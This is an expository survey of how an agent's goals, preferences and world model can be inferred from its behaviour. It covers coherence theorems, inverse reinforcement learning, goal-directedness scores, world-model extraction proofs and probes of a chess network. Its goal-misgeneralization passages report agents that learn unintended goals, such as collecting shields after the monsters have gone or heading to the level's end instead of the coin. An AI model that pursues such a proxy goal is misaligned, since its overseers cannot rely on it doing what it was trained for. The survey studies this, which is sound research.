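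Grace expects an agent that removes such conflicts to end up close to where it started. An agent that was indifferent about buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on a price of twelve than come to want one exact sequence of purchases. It will also waste less effort working against itself, so it will probably look more goal-directed. She doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people still make the inconsistent choices in Allais's problems. According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, takes the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences.

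Grace's reply depends on the claim that an agent's preferences are states of the agent and more than a summary of its choices, because otherwise conflicts between them could not put pressure on it. She says the arguments may not apply to an agent without such preferences. Shah answered that anyone who assumes an agent cares about fairly simple things has already assumed that it is goal-directed.

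The philosopher Elliott Thornley questions an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that none of the theorems people cite proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. "Dutch book" arguments, about bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. That leaves arguments like the one about fruit, which depend on assumptions about how the agent will choose.

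Thornley focuses on completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two options. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

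If this person is offered the egg with the dollar and declines, they then choose between the album and the egg alone. Their preferences allow but don't require them to decline and then take the egg alone, which would leave them a dollar short for no reason. They can instead follow the policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down, and take the album. Thornley proves that agents can always follow this policy without acting against a preference if they know what they will be offered, can predict their own later choices and have transitive strict preferences.

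Such an agent can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser. This is compatible with Shah's claim that every behaviour fits some utility function, because Thornley starts from the agent's preferences, including the gaps, while Shah starts from its behaviour. Somebody who only saw the person walk away with the album would think they liked it best.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. An AI system could use it to learn what people want. Most methods assume the agent picks the best action, or does so with random errors. People also make systematic errors, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* whether an observer could infer the errors and the reward together.

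They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. If a woman always presses "tea" on a machine that sells tea and coffee, at least three pairs fit her behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher reward | 1 | −1 | Tea |
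| Picks the lower reward | −1 | 1 | Tea |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

Watching her for longer won't help, since the pairs agree about everything she will ever do. Every reward function fits, because we can combine it with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs her policy. She might also have false beliefs about what the buttons do, a complication the example leaves out.

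Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Turning the first row into the second takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward, and these add the same few characters however complicated the person is. The pair whose planner ignores rewards is always close to the shortest, because any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and this one contains little else. The same is true of a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does, which is the twitching robot's utility function.

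By contrast, a sensible account of a real person needs a lot of detail about their errors. In experiments, for example, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that preferring short programs will favour the silly pairs over the sensible one. They prove the results about the silly pairs for any programming language in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. They conjecture that the sensible pair is longer, and support this with evidence about how complicated human errors are and how often people disagree about what is rational.

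None of this matters if we only want to predict which button the woman will press. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, points out that data can never change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions, and that either will do for prediction. But a robot that is supposed to bring her what she wants should bring tea if the first row is right and coffee if the second is. People judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what counts as roughly rational. An engineer can avoid the problem with the calculating robot in the warehouse by reading its code, which sends it along the route with the higher number.

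Some later work tests part of what earlier methods assumed. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, first applies Afriat's test to an agent's responses. If they pass, the method keeps the whole set of utility functions that fit, because picking one would be arbitrary, and uses the set to predict future responses. The observer also chooses what the agent responds to, for instance by manoeuvring a drone in front of a radar. Krishnamurthy also considers how a radar could hide its utility function from such an observer. The method helps with prediction but doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the test counts an agent as a maximiser only if it picks the best response within its budget constraint and larger responses have higher utility. It therefore excludes the second row of the table by assumption.

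### Shields after the monsters have gone

Developers may have to infer an agent's goal even when they know which reward they used to train it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) gives an example from a game called Monster Gridworld, in which an agent collects apples on a grid while monsters attack it. The agent can also pick up shields, and a monster that runs into a shielded agent destroys both itself and the shield. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once they are gone.

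The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and another on episodes of 200 steps, then watched both for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the first agent had rarely trained without them. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting more shields and fewer apples than the second agent. It did shift somewhat toward apples, so its goal seemed to fall between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters".

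Both goals lead to nearly the same behaviour in short episodes, and so to nearly the same reward, so training did little to favour one over the other. The reward contained no mistake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar case in which an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learnt to go to the end of the level, which had nearly always led to the coin in training. Unlike the rows about tea and coffee, these goals imply different behaviour, but an observer has to think of removing the monsters or moving the coin to see the difference.

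### Goals that earn their place by predicting

Even if some utility function fits any behaviour, we can ask whether attributing a goal predicts the behaviour better than a description without one. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, tried this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" description is a table that gives the triangle's next move based on its last move and what is in front of it. An "agent" description names a balloon and predicts that the triangle will usually take a shortest route to it. The method then calculates how probable the observed moves are, on average, under each kind of description. If we start by treating the two kinds as equally likely, the probability that the triangle is an agent is the agent average divided by the sum of the two averages.

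When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were over 900 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves were more than a hundred million times as probable under the device descriptions. Those descriptions also fit better when it followed the walls, though someone might have thought it wanted to avoid them. The case closest to the twitching robot was a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps. It was classified as a device with a probability of 92%, although both kinds of description predicted its moves slightly worse than giving each direction a one-in-four chance would have.

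The twitching robot's utility function can't be selected here because it isn't one of the four goals being compared. In a more general version that allows any goal a computer can represent, each extra bit in a goal's description halves the goal's starting probability, so a function copied from a long policy has almost no chance of being selected.

The method can also distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied it to programs that had to reach a target square. After the target moved, a program counted as an agent if it went to the new position or kept going to the old one, but not if it could no longer find its way anywhere.

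MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the device descriptions with pure chance. For one decision with n options, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[log q(d | s) − log(1/n)],

where q(d | s) is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of action d in situation s). The formula describes an imaginary agent that pursues U more or less reliably depending on β, and finds the β that best predicts the real one. E is the average over what the real agent does. The score is therefore the improvement over guessing.

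In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2, about 0.69, which makes the imaginary mouse do the same. With natural logarithms, the average of log q is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

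A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, with a negative β, so the formula treats the first two rows of the tea and coffee table alike. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

When nobody knows what goal an agent might have, the method searches a class of utility functions for the highest-scoring one. The class must exclude functions of the agent's own actions, or every policy without randomness would get the maximum score. For the same reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes wouldn't be informative. Even with a sensible class, the highest-scoring function can differ from the one the agent is supposed to maximise. In one experiment, an agent could earn its reward on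 any of several squares but always went to the nearest, so a utility function that rewarded only that square predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

Both proposals are instrumentalist. MacDermott and colleagues base theirs on Dennett's account of the mind, which they call instrumentalist. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on what the observer knows and can compute. They are willing to treat part of the Go program AlphaGo as an agent, even though that part picks moves without looking ahead, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of the network's numbers. The two warehouse robots have the same policy, so they would get the same score on either measure. Still, a score gives more information than the fact that some utility function fits the behaviour, because an agent can get a low score.

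The scores apply only to the situations in which they were measured. In Monster Gridworld's short episodes, "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" would score about the same. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might separate an agent's true goals from those that merely fit its behaviour by intervening on the system or by working out which algorithm its network has learnt. In 2024 they thought that research on the second approach was still at an early stage and that measuring behaviour was more practical for the time being.

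## A medical adviser and a goal-following agent: what choices reveal about an agent's model of the world

Even if we know exactly what an agent wants, we may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, because that also depends on the results it expects from its actions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease and aims to cure as many patients as possible.

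### Two models of the same patients

Each patient's blood pressure has one of two levels, 0 or 1, and may affect whether a treatment works. There are five equally common types of patient, who differ in ways nobody records, such as fitness. The table shows what happens to each type.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Not cured | Cured |
| 2 | 0 | Not cured | Cured |
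| 3 | 0 | Cured | Not cured |
| 4 | 1 | Cured | Cured |
| 5 | 0 | Not cured | Not cured |

The system can't observe the types, but it has learnt exactly how often each combination of blood pressure and result follows each treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the system recommends treatment 1.

Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Types 1 and 4 already had a blood pressure of 1, so the drug doesn't change theirs. For the other three types, the system has only seen outcomes at a blood pressure of 0. Its recommendation will depend on what it expects to happen to them at 1, and its experience is compatible with very different expectations. The next table gives two such sets of expectations, Model A and Model B, for patients who take the second drug.

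| Patient type | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not cured | Cured | Not cured | Cured |
| 2 | Not cured | Not cured | Cured | Not cured |
| 3 | Not cured | Cured | Cured | Not cured |
| 4 | Cured | Cured | Cured | Cured |
| 5 | Not cured | Cured | Cured | Not cured |
| Cure rate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

For patients who don't take the second drug, both models reproduce the first table exactly. For patients who do, a system that relies on Model A will recommend treatment 1, and one that relies on Model B will recommend treatment 0. We can't learn which model the system relies on by watching it advise patients who don't take the drug, however long we watch.

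Both are structural causal models. Such a model has an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of other variables and unobserved factors. To work out the effect of intervening on a variable, one replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Here, "blood pressure depends on the patient's type" becomes "blood pressure is 1", and the equation for being cured stays the same.

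### What an observer can still rule out

Bellot and colleagues call an AI grounded in an environment if its model gives the true probabilities of all the results of every decision it could take there. The medical system is grounded in the world without the second drug. An AI is weakly predictable under a change if an observer can rule out at least one decision because no model that fits the observations makes it the best one. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. With only two treatments, weak and strong predictability are the same.

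We can check by hand whether the medical system is predictable. Out of 100 patients, 40 have a blood pressure of 1 without the drug. Treatment 1 cures all 40 and treatment 0 cures 20. We know nothing about the other 60 once they take the drug. In the worst case for treatment 1, it cures none of the 60 and treatment 0 cures them all, so treatment 1 cures 40 patients in total and treatment 0 cures 80. In the worst case for treatment 0, it cures 20 in total and treatment 1 cures 100. So treatment 1's advantage in the system's model could be as low as −0.4, and treatment 0's could be as low as −0.8. Both bounds are negative, so we can't rule out either treatment.

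Bellot and colleagues' first theorem makes this into a general test. Suppose someone fixes a variable Z at the value z, and the AI has to decide in a context c, such as the patient's age group. For each decision d, let k(d) be the share of past cases in which Z had the value z and the context was c, and let m(d) be the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let h(d) be the share of past cases in which Z had some other value. A grounded AI is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions d and d* for which

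m(d) k(d) / [k(d) + h(d)] > [m(d*) k(d*) + h(d*)] / [k(d*) + h(d*)].

The left side is the lowest average utility that d could have after the change, and the right side is the highest that d* could have. The observer has to count all the cases in which Z had another value as failures for d and as successes for d*. If d's average utility is still higher, the AI won't choose d*. When there is no context, as in the medical example, both denominators equal 1. For the test to rule out a decision in that example, 0.4 would have to be greater than 0.2 + 0.6, or 0.2 greater than 0.4 + 0.6, and neither is true.

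The test succeeds when the intervention sets a variable to a value that was already common. Suppose 90 patients in 100 have a blood pressure of 1 without the drug, and treatment 1 would cure 60 of those 90 while treatment 0 would cure 30. With the drug, treatment 1 would cure at least 60 of the 100 patients, and treatment 0 would cure at most 40, even if it cured all of the other 10. The observer could predict that the system would choose treatment 1 without knowing anything else about its model.

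Vaguer information about the change makes prediction harder. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure is different in the new hospital, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the data. Knowing how common each blood pressure level is there helps a little. If 90% of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1, up from 40%, the lower bounds are about −0.55 for treatment 1's advantage and −1 for treatment 0's. Observations from several environments narrow the range because the system's model then has to fit all of them.

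For this, the observer needs results for both treatments as well as a record of choices, so the system must at some stage have tried even the treatment it normally avoids. The observer also has to know what the system is maximising. Bellot and colleagues consider a system that has learnt to pursue its own notion of health. If it counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who are really cured, the bounds fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how its notion of health relates to real cures, they fall to −1, the lowest possible value.

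### Which claim the medical example makes

Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to a causal model. They say in a footnote that this model is a mathematical representation that tracks the AI's behaviour, and that they make no claim about the AI's actual architecture, so on its face the assumption is about what the AI chooses.

It is a strong one, though, because it covers choices that nobody has seen. The same causal model has to account for what the system recommends now and what it will recommend when the notes mention a second drug. Suppose the system is a table with a row that reads "if the notes mention a second drug, recommend treatment 0". No such notes came up in training, so the row has never affected a recommendation. In the hospital where 90 patients in 100 have a blood pressure of 1, the theorem rules out treatment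 0, but this system will recommend it anyway. The theorem is still correct, since no grounded model describes such a system, but an observer who applied it would predict the wrong recommendation.

To rely on the prediction, we need a reason to think that what the system learnt about cures will guide it when the drug appears. The obvious reason would be that something inside it works as a belief about how blood pressure affects cures, and that news of the drug changes its choice through that belief. This is the claim about states, and we don't need the claim about the procedure as well, because the system could use such a belief without calculating an expected utility.

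### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume that an agent is good at achieving goals and prove that its policy then contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the world. They don't assume that the agent has such a model.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability. The transition function is the complete list of these probabilities, and any approximation to it within a known error counts as a world model.

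The agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to some maximum depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 succeeds at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues make no assumption about how the agent works or how it was trained.

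To estimate a probability, the observer gives the agent either-or goals and looks at what it does first. For example, a robot might face a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes and swings shut again, a figure the observer doesn't know. The robot achieves its goal if it first turns left and the door then opens at most r times in ten pushes, or if it first turns right and the door then opens more than r times in ten pushes. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%, so a perfect agent turns right when r is 2 and left when r is 3. From this switch, the observer can work out that the door opens on between about 26% and 36% of pushes, without anyone touching it. A less reliable agent may switch too early or too late, which widens the range.

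Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the whole transition function. If P is a true probability and P̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an agent that always does as well as possible at goals of depth up to 51, and a transition with a true probability of 0.5, the error bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimate is between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives the same guarantee if its maximum depth is 501, so even an unreliable agent's choices reveal a lot if it can pursue deep enough goals. Rare events are harder to estimate, because when the true probability is 0.01, the bound for the first agent is 0.02, twice the probability itself.

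The agent doesn't need to be good at every goal, because the proof uses only n either-or goals for each transition. Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tested, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learnt to achieve longer goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) later proved a version of the theorem that needs only good average performance on the test goals.

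### Agents with only immediate goals

The method doesn't work for an agent that is good only at goals it must achieve with its next action. To open a door, such an agent only has to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. It will push if pushing works 30% of the time and pulling 20%, and also if the figures are 90% and 80%. Its choices depend on which probability is larger, not on how large either is. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can narrow down the transition probabilities at all from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is perfect. Choices about longer goals can reveal more because the number of times the door is likely to open in ten pushes depends on the actual probability.

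We can learn only a little about an agent's model of the world from how it pursues a single long-term goal. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the best policy for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while the environment's transition function has 2,000 probabilities.

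*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) shows that competence at a limited range of tasks also implies only a limited model. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) think this is the normal case. They prove that, whatever failure rate we allow, an imperfect agent that looks only at its current state and goal will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who require the limit on the failure rate to hold only up to a maximum depth, but it suggests that a single rate for all goals describes a real agent poorly.

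Lu and colleagues instead test transitions one at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1, which locates the probability more precisely. For a perfect agent and a depth of 51, their error bound is just under 0.01. But they decide whether a transition passes by comparing the agent's answers with the true probability, so the tester must already know that probability. The test can show which parts of the world an agent understands, but testers can't use it to learn about parts they don't understand themselves.

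### Chance and hidden states

Richens and colleagues' proof covers agents that never randomise and can always see the state they are in. Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For agents that randomise, his proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent with a rate of one half could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, and its answers would contain no information.

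In the extension to hidden states, Cifuentes proves that one can recover the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to the agent. In his proof, the agent answers the either-or question with its first move and then moves at random. As there is no time limit, it will eventually reach the door and push it the required number of times. The agent can achieve the goal without detecting that it has, and it only has to be right about which of the two results is more likely.

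This result depends on goals that refer to the true state of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same to it, the agent can perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes also suspects that the result would not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead assume that the observer can restart the agent and put it through the same history again, and they recover a model of its future observations rather than of the hidden states.

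Nayebi's approach to hidden states uses bets. Suppose an agent can bet for or against rain. Its choice shows whether it treats rain as more or less likely than not, but it would make the same bet whether it put the chance of rain at 60% or 90%. Nayebi proves that even if the agent answers every bet of this kind perfectly, its choices may not determine its probabilities. An observer can find them by offering the agent a choice between a bet on rain and a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varying that chance until the agent switches.

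### Recoverable, stored and used

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses this model, for example to plan. They are more cautious than a realist, who might take these theorems as proof that capable agents have beliefs about the world that guide what they do.

Suppose the program of the robot with the stiff door contains the table "for r from 0 to 2, turn right; for r from 3 to 10, turn left". An observer can recover the door's probability from the table to within a few percentage points, but no entry stands for that probability. A second robot might store the probability as 0.3 and calculate its answers from that. The two robots would differ internally, as the two warehouse robots do, but they have the same policy, so the theorem applies to both.

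One reply is that nobody could build such a table for a really general agent, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth. A forum post, *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, makes the related point that a table can imitate an agent in principle but memory limits rule it out in practice. This is a good reason to expect that a very general agent works out many of its answers from something more compact. But this argument about memory is separate from the theorem, which requires only n goals for each transition, and a table of those would easily fit in a computer.

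In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) extracted world models from agents that had learnt without explicitly building one. Their agents had learnt Q-values, the estimates of future reward that Q-learning produces. An action's Q-value should equal the reward in the next state plus the discounted value of continuing from there. The method works backwards from the Q-values, looking for the next state that would make them satisfy this equation. In a maze with one goal, the method can't distinguish two squares equally far from the goal. If the agent has also learnt values for a second goal, those values will usually distinguish the squares.

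One of their agents controlled a simulated two-joint arm and had trained only on moving its fingertip to four positions. Its Q-values were fairly inaccurate, but the extracted model predicted the arm's movements very well. The researchers used this model to train new policies for goals the agent had never had, such as making the joints turn at a particular speed. These policies did almost as well as the best possible ones.

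So the agent's numbers contained enough information for a task for which it had no policy. It took a separate algorithm to extract this information and another round of training to use it. This counts against the idea that any information we can recover from an agent is a belief it acts on. But the agent may still have used the information on its own four goals. Larger networks earned more reward and also yielded more accurate models. We would expect this if good estimates of reward have to reflect how the arm moves, whether or not the network contains a separate model of that movement.

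Nayebi comes closest to a conclusion about what is inside an agent. Suppose a warehouse robot has to bet on whether an aisle is clear. Its sensors show the same thing on two mornings, but on one of them it passed a lorry unloading pallets an hour earlier. The aisle has a 25% chance of being clear that morning and a 75% chance on the other. If the robot's memory is in the same state on both mornings, it has to bet the same way, and it will win half the time on average. A robot that remembers the lorry can win 75% of the time. Nayebi proves in general that an agent can't do well on such bets unless its memory is in different states whenever the situations differ in a way that matters to the bet.

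This supports part of the claim about states, because something in the robot has to vary with the evidence and affect its choice, roughly as a belief does. That could be as simple as a switch that the lorry flips and that directly triggers the bet. The proof doesn't require the robot to have preferences as separate states, or to calculate with them.

### Intelligence without representation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in a 1991 paper, "Intelligence without representation", that the world is its own best model. He thought an agent could behave intelligently by perceiving and acting in a constant loop, without ever learning an explicit representation of its surroundings. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks. They argue that if learning a good enough policy already means learning the information in a world model, there is no "model-free" route to a general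 agent.

Engineers might follow Brooks because accurate models of complicated environments are hard to learn, and they hope to avoid the difficulty by training the policy directly. The argument weakens this motive, since according to the theorem an agent that is competent at enough long goals must have acquired the information anyway. But the argument doesn't refute Brooks's view about what goes on inside the agent. A robot that only has to avoid obstacles isn't competent in the theorem's sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Even for a general agent, the theorem requires only that one can recover the transition probabilities from its choices. The table of left and right turns meets that requirement without containing anything Brooks would have to call a representation.

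Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use the term for anything from a learned simulator to a video generator, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a world model. In that last sense, Brooks was wrong about general agents. If a world model has to be a component that the agent consults, the theorem doesn't settle whether general agents have one, and researchers have to look for it inside the network.

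The world model that Richens and colleagues recover also differs from the beliefs that Savage's theorem assigns to an agent. Those beliefs are whatever makes the agent's preferences consistent, and they may be completely wrong about the world. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities, because an agent that acted on badly mistaken ones would fail at its goals. They point out that if we instead assume the agent does well by the standards of its own model, right or wrong, the either-or questions reveal that model. But this assumes the agent has a model, which a critic like Brooks would deny.

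### Why the two theorems are compatible

Richens, Bellot and Everitt worked on both papers. The finding that one can reconstruct a whole world model from an agent's choices is compatible with the finding that nobody can tell which of two models the medical system relies on, because the two concern different parts of what an agent might know.

The either-or method recovers the probable results of the agent's own actions, which for the medical system are the two treatments. If the system treated one patient after another and could pursue goals such as "cure more than six of the next ten", the method would recover how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and result. Model A and Model B contain the same figures for this. They differ only about what happens when somebody else fixes the patient's blood pressure, which the system can't do. If prescribing the second drug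 were also one of its actions, a competent system would have to know whether treatment 0 with that drug cures 20% or 80% of patients, and the either-or method would recover that figure too.

Richens and colleagues make the same point in general terms. When a state consists of several variables, the transition function usually doesn't determine which variables influence which others. An agent can achieve any goal in a fixed environment without knowing these influences, but it may need to know them if the environment changes. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes must have learnt a causal model. An agent therefore has to know more to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals in an old one, and so does anyone who wants to predict what it will do there.

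Choices reveal even less about what an agent expects would have happened to the same patient under a different decision. Two treatments that each cure half of all patients might cure the same half or opposite halves. Switching everyone from one treatment to the other harms nobody in the first case and half of the patients in the second. Nayebi proves that such questions can't in general be answered from an agent's policy, even if the agent performs perfectly on every test goal. Bellot and colleagues reach a similar result about fairness. They define a decision as fair to someone if that person could have expected the same result had they belonged to another group, and any behaviour is compatible with a system whose model makes its decisions fair in this sense.

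## Chess, Go and Sokoban programs: whether strong play comes from search

A chess program is built to win, it gets the whole board as input, and the rules fix the result of every move. If we model a strong program as choosing the move that gives it the best chance of winning, we predict that it will play the winning move whenever there is exactly one.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle in which White can win only by moving a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. Black's only legal reply is to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate from h4. A program can find this by tree search, which means trying each move, each reply and each move after that. With about 30 legal moves a turn, that is about 27,000 sequences (30 × 30 × 30). A player might instead recognise a familiar pattern, in which White gives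 up a knight to draw a pawn out of the rook's way, and play the move without calculating. Both methods lead to the same move here, but they might differ if Black had a distant bishop that could capture the rook on h4, because a search would find the capture and a rough pattern might not include it.

### Strong play from a network alone

The best game programs of the past decade combine a neural network with search. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, has a network with two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output predicts the result of the game. A search program uses the policy to decide which moves to explore and the value to judge the positions it reaches. It returns most often to moves that have led to good positions, then plays the move it has visited most.

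During training, the policy learns to match how often the search visits each move. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) similarly describes how AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, trains its fast network to reproduce the output of a slow program that contains both the network and a tree search. After enough training, the network can choose moves with the search switched off. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess when it plays this way.

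In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), this network can reach grandmaster strength without search.

"Without search" here means that no program outside the network steps through future moves. The network might still do something similar internally, and Jenner and colleagues raise this possibility for Ruoss's network because it resembles Leela's. It's impossible to tell from a network's moves whether it does this. For example, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* applies the label "long-term planning" to a position in which a network finds a famous king walk by the grandmaster Nigel Short, but a network could also have learnt to recognise that kind of walk.

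### Probes and interventions

Researchers can find out more by examining the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They train a probe, a small separate program, to predict some quantity from these numbers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network that learnt to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The network never received a picture of the board, but probes could predict the contents of each square from the network's activations, most naturally as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

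A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe could still read the warehouse robot's stored values perfectly after they stopped controlling its wheels. A probe can also compute much of the information itself, so researchers compare its accuracy with that of a probe on an untrained network.

An intervention tests whether a network uses the information found in its activations. The researcher keeps the input fixed, changes some activations and checks whether the output changes as expected. In the Othello network, editing the internal representation of the board changes the predicted moves to fit the edited board, which is strong evidence that the network relies on that representation. Interventions also need to be compared with other changes to the network, because damaging almost any part of it can make it play worse.

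### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker version of Leela could not. For each one, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board while copying in the activations for a single square from its run on the changed board.

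The square where White's next move would land was unusually important to the network's choice of its current move. A network that doesn't look ahead has no special reason to use information about that square, such as h4 when it is deciding whether to move a knight to g6. Copying in activations for the next-move square at the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the one the researchers had changed and the one where the first move lands, averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

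They also found a route by which the information travels. Transformers have attention heads, which pass information between positions, in this case squares of the board. One head in Leela often passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. The head's links between squares form a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. Setting only the number for that link to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and did far more damage than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

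Other heads link squares that a particular piece can travel between. If the later move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the "rook heads" from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, so that the network couldn't use them to compute what the rook would do there. In puzzles with a long enough solution, blocking the heads for the piece making the later move cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe could also predict the move White would make after its immediate move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

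So Leela's network does more than match the current position to a pattern, at least in hard puzzles chosen because they seemed to need look-ahead. But Jenner and colleagues tested only whether it follows one line of play, and a search compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network also considers alternative lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead. How much it does so varies greatly between positions.

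### Winning moves that the network finds and drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela's network often fails to play a winning move that its look-ahead finds. They read off the move the network would choose at each layer if the later layers did nothing. In thousands of puzzles, some middle layer ranked the right move first, but the final output ranked a different move first. Using Jenner's selection criteria, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 that it "forgot" in this way. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles were forced checkmates.

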